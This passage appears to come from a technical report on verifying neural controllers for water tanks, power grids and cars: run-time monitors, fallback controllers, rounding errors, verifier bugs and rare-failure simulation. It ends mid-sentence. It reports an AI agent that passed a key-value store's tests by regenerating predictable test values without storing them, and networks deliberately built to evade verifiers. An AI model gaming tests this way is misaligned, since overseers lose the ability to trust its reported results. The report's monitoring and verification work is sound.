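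The ModelPlex method turns such assumptions into run-time monitors, programs that check during operation whether the system obeys stated conditions. The theorem prover KeYmaera X derives a formula from the verified model and proves that any measurements satisfying it fit the model. For Mitsch and Platzer's tank, the formula requires that the inflow was within the permitted range, that no more than ε has passed since the last decision, and that the new level equals the old level plus inflow times elapsed time. In practice, the monitor has to allow some slack around the predicted level. Mitsch and Platzer derive the formula automatically because it is easy to get wrong by hand. For instance, an engineer might require the clock to read zero because the program resets it at every decision, but the clock has advanced by the time the monitor checks it.

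They describe three monitors, including a controller monitor, which checks each command before it reaches the equipment, and a model monitor, which compares the plant's actual movement with what the model allows. In the example, the model monitor would detect both the late decision and the excessive rise, but only once the level had reached 9.04 m. An alarm set at 9 m would also be too late.

The third, a prediction monitor, avoids this problem by computing the worst state the plant could reach before the next decision, assuming the plant departs from the model by no more than a stated amount. If that state is unsafe, a fallback controller takes over at once. For the tank, allowing for an extra 0.04 m per step lowers the guard from 8.90 m to 8.86 m, which reduces storage by 20 m³, or three minutes of supply at peak demand. If the level sensor can read 0.03 m too low, the guard must drop another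 0.03 m. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose exact state the monitor cannot observe.

Someone still has to justify the 0.04 m from measurements. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible if there is no limit on how far the plant can depart from the model. In that case, the monitor can only raise the alarm as early as possible.

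### Fallback controllers

In the Simplex architecture, which control engineers have used since the 1990s, a decision module switches between a high-performance controller that they cannot prove safe and a simpler one that they can. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors play a similar role but also check that the plant follows the model.

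Damare and colleagues applied Simplex to a simulated microgrid (a small local grid) with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controlled the voltage of the solar inverter. The fallback was a droop controller, a simple proportional rule that power engineers have long used. When the microgrid was connected to the main grid, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the droop controller. This faster response might justify using the neural network.

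The switching rule depends on the idea of a recoverable state, one from which the fallback can keep the plant safe indefinitely. Before each step of length η, the decision module estimates the value of h at the end of the step:

ĥ(x, u) = h(x) + η·h′ + (η²/2)·h″ + …

It then subtracts λ, the largest possible error in this estimate, and switches to the fallback if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the plant could leave the range of states for which λ is valid. Damare and colleagues prove that a system following this rule stays safe if it starts in a recoverable state.

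They also checked that the rule isn't too cautious. They replaced the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage, and ran it 100 times. The fallback took over after 127.4 steps on average, while a violation would have come after 130.2 steps without it. At 3.2 milliseconds per step, that is a margin of about nine milliseconds. They also searched for small input changes that would make the network output a dangerous command. From 100,000 starting states for each of three configurations, they found 8, 6 and 5 such cases. All of them broke the voltage limit when the network ran alone, and none did with the fallback in place.

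The theorem applies to an equation-based model of the microgrid, while the tests ran on a more detailed simulator. In the grid-connected configuration, the model's voltages differed from the simulator's by at most 0.08%, and the switch came 0.46% below the limit on average, which left some room for error. But the theorem does not account for such differences, and Damare and colleagues leave noise and other uncertainty to future work. They also left out runs in which the battery changes between charging and discharging, which a microgrid is quite likely to do after it loses its main supply.

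A fallback for a resilience claim has to do more than avoid danger. The simplest fallback for the tank, stopping the pumps, can never cause an overflow, but at peak demand the level would drop from 8.9 m to 1 m in just under ten hours. A better fallback runs the pumps at full rate below 6 m and stops them above that level. It ignores the electricity price but is simple enough to prove safe at both limits. Once it has brought the level to about 6 m, it also ensures the tank recovers in time from a two-hour cut.

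The fallback also has to survive the disturbance. If it runs on the same computer as the network and the power cut shuts that computer down, a proof about the fallback's behaviour is useless. A faulty level sensor could also give the network, the monitor and the fallback the same wrong reading.

The system also needs a rule for returning control to the network. Damare and colleagues return control only when h is large compared with how fast it is changing, so that the two controllers don't keep alternating. They didn't need to prove this rule correct, because the switch to the fallback protects the plant even if the network resumes control too early.

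### A neural car controller with and without a guard

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of a learned controller with and without such protection. In its simulations, a car follows another on a single-lane highway. At each decision, a neural network chooses to brake, hold the car's speed or accelerate.

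They first proved a rule for the following car. Let p₁ and v₁ be its position and speed, and b the weakest braking that it can rely on. Let p₂, v₂ and B be the position, speed and strongest possible braking of the car in front, and L the length of a car. The following car can still avoid a collision if

p₁ + v₁²/(2b) + L < p₂ + v₂²/(2B).

The rule requires a gap large enough that, if both cars brake now, the one behind stops at least a car's length short of the one in front. Before the car behind may hold its speed or accelerate, the gap must also allow for the distance it could travel and the speed it could gain before its next decision. KeYmaera X proved that a car that obeys the rule never hits the one in front, however long the trip.

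Next, they used a verifier called NCubeV to find every region of states in which the network breaks the rule. Breaking it once doesn't always lead to a crash, so they ran simulations from those regions. In one set the front car drove normally, and in the other it made an emergency stop. Separately, they ran 1,000 simulations from randomly chosen states in which braking could still prevent a crash.

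| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Regions in which the network breaks the rule | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from these regions, front car drives normally | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from these regions, front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes in 1,000 random runs, front car brakes hard, no guard | 996 | 0 |
| The same with a guard | 0 | not reported |

The first network had learned in traffic where the front car rarely braked hard. It performed well there but crashed in 99.6% of the random runs where the front car braked and the network's own car had only the weakest braking allowed. Prebet and colleagues then tried two kinds of guard. A monitor braked whenever the network chose an action that broke the rule, while a shield picked the permitted action that the network ranked highest. Neither guarded version crashed in 1,000 runs, and both earned about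 three times the unguarded network's score on the measure used in training.

The second network is more worrying because random testing missed its failures. Prebet and colleagues trained it with frequent emergency stops, and it completed all 1,000 random runs without a crash. The verifier still found thousands of states from which the network crashed, even when the front car drove normally. The counts for the two networks aren't directly comparable, because the second check covered up to five cars and assumed a fixed braking force. Neither count is a crash rate, because the simulations started from states where the verifier had already found a fault.

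The guard's perfect record also has limits. The monitor was a Python version without the full method's verified code generation. The guard is meant to intervene only while its surroundings match the model, but the simulator departed from the model so often that a strict check would have left the guard inactive in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore relaxed the check.

Prebet and colleagues found other mismatches between the model and the simulator. In the networks supplied with the case study, "brake" lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. They therefore trained new networks. In 221 simulations with the second network, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which the proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these emergency-stop crashes, which disappeared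 with finer steps. In almost all of these cases, however, the network itself still caused a crash.

### From small grids to large ones

A proof for one tank or two cars involves only a few variables, while a national grid has thousands. Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, try to construct a single Lyapunov-type function, which they call an energy function, that works for a whole class of power grids. Its value should fall after a fault as the grid settles.

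The energy function is the sum of contributions from all the grid's components, divided by the number of state variables. Nine small neural networks compute these contributions, with one network for each type of component, such as a generator bus, a line or a pair of buses. The same nine networks can therefore be used for a grid of any size or layout.

Han and colleagues began with 200 small grids of 6 to 15 buses and 50 medium ones of 50 to 99 buses. For each small grid, a solver searched the whole permitted range of states and equipment settings for a violation. If the solver finds none, the function is proved for that grid, although the proof allows it to rise very slightly where the grid is almost at rest. The solver is too slow for the medium grids, so they checked those by sampling. They argue that if the function is proved on enough small grids and passes the samples on enough medium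 ones, a rigorous guarantee for the medium grids is "almost assured". The final test used 50 small grids and 100 large ones that were not in the training set. The large grids had at least 200 buses, and each got 100 million samples.

The function eventually passed this final test, but Han and colleagues first had to add new grids to the training set three times because it failed. Each time, it had already passed every check on the small and medium training grids. The "almost assured" guarantee is based on those checks, and the failures are evidence that passing them doesn't reliably predict how the function will do on other grids.

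Grid size could matter because the function adds up terms for pairs of buses. Each bus belongs to 14 pairs in a 15-bus grid and 199 in a 200-bus grid, so errors that are negligible in the small grid could accumulate in the large one. Sampling may not reveal them, because a 200-bus grid has at least 200 state variables. Splitting each variable's range in half already gives more than 10⁶⁰ combinations, and 100 million samples can reach only a minute fraction of them. The samples are good evidence that violations are rare among random states, but a Lyapunov argument needs the function to fall along the whole path the grid takes after a fault.

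A second experiment in the same study shows that results from small grids can transfer badly to large ones. Han and colleagues trained networks to recognise when a microgrid will settle after a small disturbance, using one microgrid at a time. When networks trained on a 4-bus microgrid classified a setting of that microgrid as stable, they were right every time in the tests. On a 123-bus microgrid, only 7% of the settings they classified as stable were. Networks trained on the 123-bus microgrid made no such errors on any of the three microgrids tested. Han and colleagues then removed one bus at a time from the 123-bus microgrid, and the condition held in 40 of 42 cases. An operator who wants to show that the grid survives the loss of a component would need to know about the other two. The energy function is a different object, learned from hundreds of layouts, so this experiment doesn't refute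 it.

The energy function is still useful. On a 5-bus grid, it identified a larger region of attraction than the standard formula did, so an operator could rely on recovery from more severe faults. In simulations of short circuits on grids with up to 118 buses, it behaved as required, within the stated tolerance, in all 4,000 scenarios. But Han and colleagues chose only scenarios in which the grid remained stable.

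The model also limits which disturbances the function can cover. Han and colleagues motivate their work with the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which affected about 60 million people and which they attribute to voltage instability. But their large-grid model treats the size of each voltage as constant, so even a complete proof for the Iberian grid with this model would not cover a voltage collapse.

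## Why a proof may not hold for the deployed system

A correct proof may not apply to the deployed system, for example if it relies on a grid model that leaves out voltage collapse. Similar mismatches can arise in the computer's arithmetic, the verifier, the wording of the requirement, the code around the neural network and the sensors that supply its inputs.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

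Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, which can have endlessly many digits. A computer keeps only a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) it can represent only even numbers. The computer therefore rounds 2⁵³ + 1 back to 2⁵³. Working from left to right, it gets

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

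A neuron may add hundreds of products, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. Graphics processors split a sum across many parallel units, so the order can even change from one run to the next.

Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by computing an interval instead of a single number. They round the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact real-number result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this isn't enough if the deployed computer may add numbers in any order. For some inputs and some order of calculation, the verifier's interval misses an output that the computer can produce. In the sum above, a verifier that calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 never has to round, so its interval contains only the exact answer,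 1. A deployed computer that adds in the other order outputs 0.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on networks they had designed to behave differently in different computing environments. One of these networks recognised 98.11% of handwritten digits in some environments and 0.11% in others. Every configuration missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the four tests.

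These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so the result matters most to an operator who buys a network from a supplier it can't fully trust. Rounding seems to do much less damage in networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false certificates on three ordinary image classifiers. A certificate is a proof that no change to an image up to a given size will alter the network's answer. Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, and none at the sizes researchers normally test. After Murray altered the networks' weights, between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates at normal sizes were false.

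Murray's remedy is to demand a larger margin. A classifier picks the class with the highest score. Let m be the computed lead of that score over another class's score, L the most that the lead can change per unit of change in the input, and ε the largest change allowed. The usual check is m > Lε. Murray's version is

m > Lε + E₁ + E₂,

where E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the original input and E₂ bounds it for every input within ε. The bounds hold for any order of addition, although the machine-checked version of the proof covers only one order.

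The extra margin lowers the share of inputs that can be certified, slightly on some tasks and sharply on others. For handwritten digits, the share of test images that Murray could certify fell from 95.74% to 95.50%. For small colour photographs, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, and measuring the network at higher precision raised it to 32.95%. The method certified nothing with 16-bit numbers, a format preferred for some AI hardware.

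Another approach is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of why rounding matters. The function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of S-shaped functions called sigmoids because it takes less computation, never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes decreases. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input about 0.000003 larger gives 0.93749994. Software verifiers can detect this kind of problem in principle, but they are still far from handling whole networks. On 912 test programs with known answers, eight leading tools gave the correct verdict in 11% of cases on average and a wrong one in 3%.

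For the town's water tank, a margin in the proved property should be enough. In a network with a few dozen neurons, rounding would probably shift the pump command by much less than 0.01 m³ an hour. That flow is negligible, but the shift could still start a pump if the pump's software treats any positive command as "on". The company could prevent this by proving that the command is at most −1, instead of at most zero, when the water level is above 8.9 m. It could also run the network on a processor that always adds in the same order and have the verifier follow that order. Szász and colleagues expect sound verification of deployed networks to need strong assumptions of this kind.

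### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are large programs, and they have bugs. Researchers usually look for these bugs by comparing tools. If one tool reports a proof and another finds a valid counterexample, the proof is wrong. This method misses a wrong proof when no tool can find a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool could find a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound. ACT's 200 proofs in 2026 are for the same benchmark and are hard to check for the same reason.

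Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created *SoundnessBench* to test verification tools on cases with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at a few chosen points while resisting attack elsewhere. They kept the 206 planted counterexamples that strong automated attacks had failed to find. Any tool that reports a proof for one of these cases must be wrong.

α,β-CROWN reported 10 false proofs in one of its two modes, and so did NeuralSAT. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported none, though neither could handle the transformers. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to a software library that both tools use. Some networks average their inputs over a small window that slides across the image. The library assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width, and it silently computed wrong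 bounds when it didn't. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. An operator who had run both tools as a cross-check would have seen them agree on a false proof. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown.

Counterexamples can also be wrong. Earlier competitions accepted an input as a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of breaking the property. One tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it with an input that didn't quite break it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers ran every submitted input through one fixed version of the software and checked the result without a tolerance. An input whose output fell short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001 still earned points but no longer counted as evidence against another tool's proof. Using the same version makes the verdicts reproducible,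 although a counterexample very close to the limit might still fail on a different computer.

Under these rules, the organisers recorded 94 faulty results for NeuralSAT, 58 for an older tool called nnenum, and one for α,β-CROWN. The totals include both incorrect answers and missing counterexamples, so they don't show how many proofs were unsound.

### Proofs that a second program can check

When a verifier reports a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on that input, but a report that the property is proved is much harder to check because it covers infinitely many inputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends that verifiers produce a proof that a second, much simpler program can check. For a branch-and-bound search, the proof has to show that the cases cover every input in X and that the property holds in each case. The operator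 then has to trust only the checker, which can be small enough for someone to verify.

Progress has been slow, and only a handful of verifiers produce proofs. Marabou's checker is built into Marabou and uses ordinary computer arithmetic, so it is open to the rounding problems described above. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first certified checker. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that writes its proofs in a standard format for an independent checker, and the proofs were valid in the vast majority of tests.

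One reason is that the proofs are often very large, and a verifier may have to switch off some of its shortcuts while it writes them, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains. The method for shrinking proofs in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) adds 7% to 20% to the running time. The competition's organisers regard compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal. The tank's network is so small that the extra time and storage should hardly matter.

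A proof can also depend on results that the theorem prover has not checked. Proofs about a controller and its plant often take one fact about the neural network from a separate verifier. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes a system in which such facts enter the theorem prover as axioms, which it accepts without proof. Even if every later step is machine-checked, the conclusion still depends on the verifier's result being correct. *TorchLean* (2026) instead checks outside results against a single formal definition of the network, but the fast routines that run the network remain unverified.

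### The requirement gap and the model gap

If the arithmetic and the verifier are both sound, the proof shows that the system meets the written requirement in a model of its surroundings. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe three gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between the written requirement and what people want. The model gap is the difference between the model and the real world. The evaluation gap occurs when a system passes its checks even though it breaks the written requirement in a situation that the model includes. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap, which testing usually leaves open.

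Their main example is an AI agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a database that keeps each value under a name. The agent's program was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The test values were predictable, so the program regenerated them on request. Nobody had written down that a store must keep the values it receives, which was a requirement gap. The use of predictable test values was a model gap, because real users store arbitrary data. A proof based on the same requirement and model would not have exposed the problem.

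A requirement can omit something, be ambiguous, conflict with another requirement or go out of date. Claim S for the tank requires only that the level stay between 1 m and 9 m. A network could satisfy it by switching the pumps on and off every five minutes, which would soon wear out the motors. If the town later builds a hospital on a hill, 1 m of water may no longer give enough pressure, and the proof of S would still be valid but less useful.

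Models also go out of date, so a routine improvement to the plant can invalidate a proof even if the AI is unchanged. The proof of S assumes that the pumps deliver at most 600 m³ an hour. Suppose the company replaces them with pumps that deliver 750. When the town is drawing 100 m³ an hour, the level can now rise by almost 11 cm between decisions, so a tank at 8.90 m can pass 9 m before the next command.

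Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify either gap as closed. People find it easier to judge a concrete outcome than to state a general rule, and they often discover what they want only after using a system. Recording their judgment of every possible case would require a complete list of the conditions that could matter, which amounts to a model that leaves out nothing relevant. A program trained to predict their judgments could match every past judgment and still get a new case wrong.

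The proposed remedy is to keep narrowing the gaps. The operator collects evidence after deployment, revises the requirement or the model when people reject what the system does, and then verifies the system again. Important assumptions should be written down, monitored and given version numbers. For the tank, the maximum pump rate would be one such assumption, and ordering new pumps would require a new proof. Run-time monitors can check these assumptions, but only those that someone thought to include.

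### The code around the proof

A verified component has to exchange data with unverified code. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems, programs that run on several computers and have to keep their data consistent. All three had machine-checked proofs of correctness. By reading and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connected the proved part to the network and the disk. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools.

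The proofs had largely worked, since none of the bugs was an error in the design of the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) makes the same point. But a server that crashes because of the connecting code is just as unavailable to users as one with a faulty protocol.

A learned controller has the same kind of connecting code. Networks usually work with inputs scaled to a standard range, so the tank's software might divide the level by 10 before passing it on. Suppose an engineer installs a new sensor and the software now divides by 12. A level of 9 m then reaches the network as 0.75, the value that used to mean 7.5 m, and the pumps keep running. The verified property of the network still holds, but the network won't reliably stop the pumps until the real level reaches about 10.7 m, which is above the top of the 10 m tank.

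One remedy is to include more of the system in the proof. Scaling is a simple calculation that can be added to the network as an extra layer, so that the verifier covers it too. For each of nine control tasks, one of the competition's benchmarks combines the controller, the plant's dynamics and the safety constraints into one large network that ordinary verifiers can check.

Another remedy is to compare the running software with the verified model. The developers of the Confidential Consortium Framework, a platform for secure cloud services, recorded what their program did and checked each step against the formal specification. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) reports that this revealed bugs they could not have found by verifying the specification alone. They now run the comparison automatically as part of their routine tests. In the tank example,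 the same check would catch the scaling error at the first reading, when a measured level of 6 m reached the network as 0.5 instead of 0.6. However, the check can find only mismatches that occur while the program is being recorded.

### Perception

To prove that a network detects damaged insulators on power lines, an engineer would have to define the set of all images that show a damaged insulator. Nobody can write down a formula for that set, or for the set of images that show a pedestrian, which is why companies train networks for these tasks.

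Researchers therefore prove something narrower, that the network's answer for an image with a known label stays the same when the pixels change slightly. Ladner and colleagues describe several benchmarks of this type. The traffic-sign benchmark covers small pixel changes to nine photographs. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved none of its 45 cases, and even 45 proofs would not show that the network recognises a sign covered in snow. Another benchmark covers movements of a robot's camera, but only of about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

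Some researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes. In one benchmark, one neural network classifies handwritten digits and a second generates slanted versions of them. The verifier has to show that the first network still classifies the slanted digits correctly. This covers a change that limits on individual pixels describe poorly, but the property now depends on how accurately the second network imitates real handwriting, which again has to be measured.

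The best available remedy is to divide the claim in two. The proof shows that the controller is safe as long as the perception error stays within a stated limit, and measurements show how often the error stays within that limit. This works well for the tank, where the proof can allow for a sensor error of 3 cm and an engineer can check the sensor against a dipstick. The car controller in the study by Prebet and colleagues also received its distances and speeds as numbers. If a camera had to estimate them, the proof would need a limit on the camera's error.

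With images, the limit usually has to be a probability, and probabilities are easy to misuse. Suppose tests show that a network misses one damaged insulator in 200. Two inspections in a row could still miss close to one in 200, because dirt or an awkward angle that hides a crack from the camera on the first flight will probably hide it on the second as well. Multiplying the two probabilities to get one in 40,000 would be a mistake, because the errors are not independent.

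### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Researchers disagree about how far proofs can support claims about the physical world, given these gaps. The most ambitious proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They propose that a high-stakes AI system should have three things: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of harm.

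One argument for formal verification is that a capable AI system may face situations that nobody tested. A proof also requires the developer to state its assumptions, so outsiders can examine them. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme it launched under Dalrymple to develop this approach. The intended applications include electricity networks.

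In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as the symbols match it. For threats such as an engineered virus, nobody has a model of the human body that is nearly accurate enough, or could take the measurements such a model would need. He also doubts that a physical machine could carry a certificate that others can simply check, as software can, because someone would have to keep inspecting the machine to confirm that it still matches its description.

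Krentsel and colleagues argue that the same doubt applies to ordinary software, even without the difficulties of biology or physics. The key-value store had a gap in its requirement and another in its model. They do not reject proof and cite several real systems in which it has worked, but one of these, IronFleet, is also among the three in which Fonseca and colleagues found bugs.

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can reply that the 2024 proposal defines its guarantee relative to a world model, so the guarantee does not cover certainty about the world. The model can also be cautious and cover a wider range of behaviour than anyone expects. For the tank, the company could assume that the pumps deliver up to 800 m³ an hour instead of 600. The level could then rise by just under 12 cm between decisions, and the guard would have to stop the pumps at 8.88 m instead of 8.90 m. The proof would still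 hold with the new pumps, but the tank would lose 10 m³ of usable storage.

A cautious model of the tank can still give useful results because the tank obeys one simple law, that the change in volume equals water in minus water out. Caution is a greater limitation on a power grid, where the independently varying loads in Giraud and colleagues' study probably contributed to ceilings that were too high to be useful. If a model were so cautious that it let an attacker send any command to any power station, no controller could be proved safe in it.

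A second reply is that AI will make proofs much easier to produce. Some evidence already supports this. Murray used AI systems to develop both the mathematics and the machine-checked proofs of the method for handling rounding errors. Murray still had to check by hand that the definitions, axioms and main theorems expressed the intended meaning, because a proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is the right one to prove. Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps mainly with the evaluation gap. Krentsel and colleagues expect that as AI makes software easier to write, the scarce resources will be human judgment about requirements and realistic tests of the model.

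Dickson's objection is weaker for critical infrastructure than for biology, because engineers have good equations for tanks, pumps and power lines and can measure most of the quantities involved. It is much stronger for the parts of a claim that depend on human behaviour, attackers or camera images. The objection also matters less when operators have time to notice that the model is wrong and respond. If the tank's level rises past 8.9 m with the pumps running, the company has more than 50 minutes before the water reaches the top at 10 m, whereas a voltage collapse on a national grid can be over in seconds.

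## Searching for rare failures in simulation

To use simulated runs as evidence, engineers need a scenario distribution, which gives the probability of each disturbance and starting condition, and a pass/fail monitor, a program that checks whether each run failed. They use the results to estimate how often the real system would fail, assuming the simulator is accurate.

### Judging and counting the runs

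The monitor for the tank's resilience claim R must check that the level stays above 1 m and returns to 5 m within six hours. The deadline lets a program reach a verdict once the six hours are over. If R required only that the level recover "eventually", no finite simulation could show that it had failed to recover, since it might still do so later. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) draws the same distinction between showing that a bad event can happen, which takes one example, and showing that a good event never happens, which takes an argument.

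R doesn't specify how long the level must stay at 5 m after reaching it, and such details can greatly change the result. *Compound Environmental Operating Stress and Cyber-Induced Pump Disruption in Water Distribution Networks* (2026) reports 192 simulated attacks on the pump controls of two standard test networks. Water delivery recovered after every attack. Pressure returned to its target in 129 cases but recovered durably in only 103. The recovery rate is therefore 100%, 67% or 54%, depending on what the monitor checks.

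In plain Monte Carlo simulation, the computer draws scenarios at random from the distribution and reports the share that fail. Computer scientists speak of statistical model checking when they do this for a precisely stated property and guarantee the accuracy of the estimate. If ε is the largest acceptable error and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of runs:

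N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), N is 18,445 simulation runs. It is the same for a tank and a national grid, which makes sampling attractive for systems too large to check exhaustively. *Verification of interlocking systems using statistical model checking* (2016) used a similar bound for railway interlockings, the equipment that prevents signals from sending two trains onto conflicting routes.

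Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin of error because it has to hold whatever the failure rate is. In the water company's simulation, 9,940 of 10,000 power cuts (99.4%) met R. The inequality gives an error of up to 1.4 points, so the true rate could be as low as 98.0%, and the company hasn't shown the required 99%. An exact calculation for the same result gives a range of 99.2% to 99.5%, which is enough to show that the requirement is met.

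### Why rare failures defeat plain sampling

R allows one failure in 100 power cuts. Other claims are much stricter, and *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) puts the failure probabilities of highly reliable systems between 10⁻³ and 10⁻²⁰ or lower. An error of one percentage point is useless at that scale, so engineers look at the error relative to the probability p. For rare failures it is about

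1/√(Np).

An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. If p is one in a million, that takes 10⁸ runs, or more than three years of computing at one run per second. With 18,445 runs, the company would most likely see no failures and could conclude only that p is below about one in 6,000.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose the power fails when the tank is at 5 m and the town is drawing its maximum. The level falls by 0.8 m an hour and reaches the 1 m floor after five hours. Suppose also that power cuts last 30 minutes on average and that the chance of the power returning in the next minute is always the same. The probability that a cut lasts longer than t hours is then e^(−2t), which for five hours is 0.000045, or one in 22,000. Plain sampling would need 2.2 million runs to estimate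 this probability to within 10%.

Now let the computer draw cuts that last five hours on average. The tank falls below the floor in 37% of the runs. Each of these failures has to count for less, so the computer multiplies it by a weight, the likelihood of that cut in the real distribution divided by its likelihood in the artificial one:

w(t) = 2e^(−2t) / 0.2e^(−0.2t) = 10e^(−1.8t).

A failure caused by a cut of just over five hours counts as about 0.0012 of a failure. The computer adds up the weights of all the failures and divides by the number of runs. About 1,300 runs now give the same 10% accuracy.

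On a power grid, nobody knows in advance which faults to make more common in the simulation. *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (2025) uses the cross-entropy method, which learns this in rounds. In each round, the computer simulates a batch of line faults, keeps the ones that strain the grid most, and shifts the distribution towards the lines and fault durations that caused them, until the distribution settles. *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (2026) applies the method to faults that go on to overload another line in the western North American grid. After the search, the paper fixes the learned distribution and estimates the probability of these overloads from a fresh batch of runs. The estimate still refers to the original fault probabilities as long as the learned distribution can produce every fault that could happen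 and all other randomness in the simulator stays the same.

The learned distribution may almost never produce an important kind of failure. Suppose that in one power cut in 100, the tank's level sensor reads 2 m too high, so the tank holds 3 m instead of 5 m. A cut of 2.5 hours is then enough to reach the floor. The probability of this combination is 0.000067, higher than that of a five-hour cut with a working sensor. A search that learned to lengthen the cuts but stopped sampling the faulty sensor would miss 60% of the failures. The results of the remaining runs would vary little, so the calculated error would look small.

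Tests on artificial problems show the same weakness. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) proposes a new method and compares it with two others, which gave biased estimates. The bias tended to grow as failures became rarer and the number of samples fell. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) therefore argues that anyone who uses a learned distribution has to certify how well it covers the failures.

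### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting keeps the real probabilities but restarts the runs that come closest to failure. Suppose the tank starts at 7 m and the level has a one in ten chance of falling each further metre before the power returns. It has to fall six metres to reach 1 m, so the probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

The computer starts 5,400 runs at 7 m and stops each one when the power returns or the level reaches 6 m. About 540 runs reach 6 m. The computer saves the simulator's state in each of these and starts 5,400 new runs from the saved states, with fresh random events. About 540 of the new runs reach 5 m, and the computer repeats the process down to 1 m. The estimated probability of reaching 1 m before the power returns is the product of the six observed fractions.

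At each level, the relative variance (the square of the relative error) is

(1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 5,400) = 1/600.

In the ideal case, the variances of the six levels add up to 1/100, which gives a relative error of 10%. This takes 32,400 short runs in total instead of 100 million full ones.

Real simulations fall short of this ideal because many of the restarted runs share the same history, so they are not independent. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the method's efficiency also depends strongly on how the engineer chooses the levels. Levels that ignore time can be a poor choice. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) points out that older automatic methods count how many events separate a state from failure, which doesn't help when the failure comes from one event that takes unusually long, such as a slow repair.

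The simulator also has to generate the random events during the run. If it fixes the length of the power cut at the start, every restarted copy runs identically and splitting achieves nothing. For the tank, the simulator should instead determine at random each minute whether the power returns.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) used splitting to estimate the probability that an overloaded network never recovers. With the same amount of computation, splitting did better than plain sampling for probabilities of one in 1,000 or less. Plain sampling is therefore probably good enough for R's limit of one in 100. For rarer failures, splitting also has the advantage of usable confidence intervals, whereas the error of importance sampling is hard to bound, according to *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015).

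### Adaptive stress testing

An engineer who wants to fix a controller needs an example of a failure more than a percentage. Falsification is the search for any scenario in which the system fails. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely one. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

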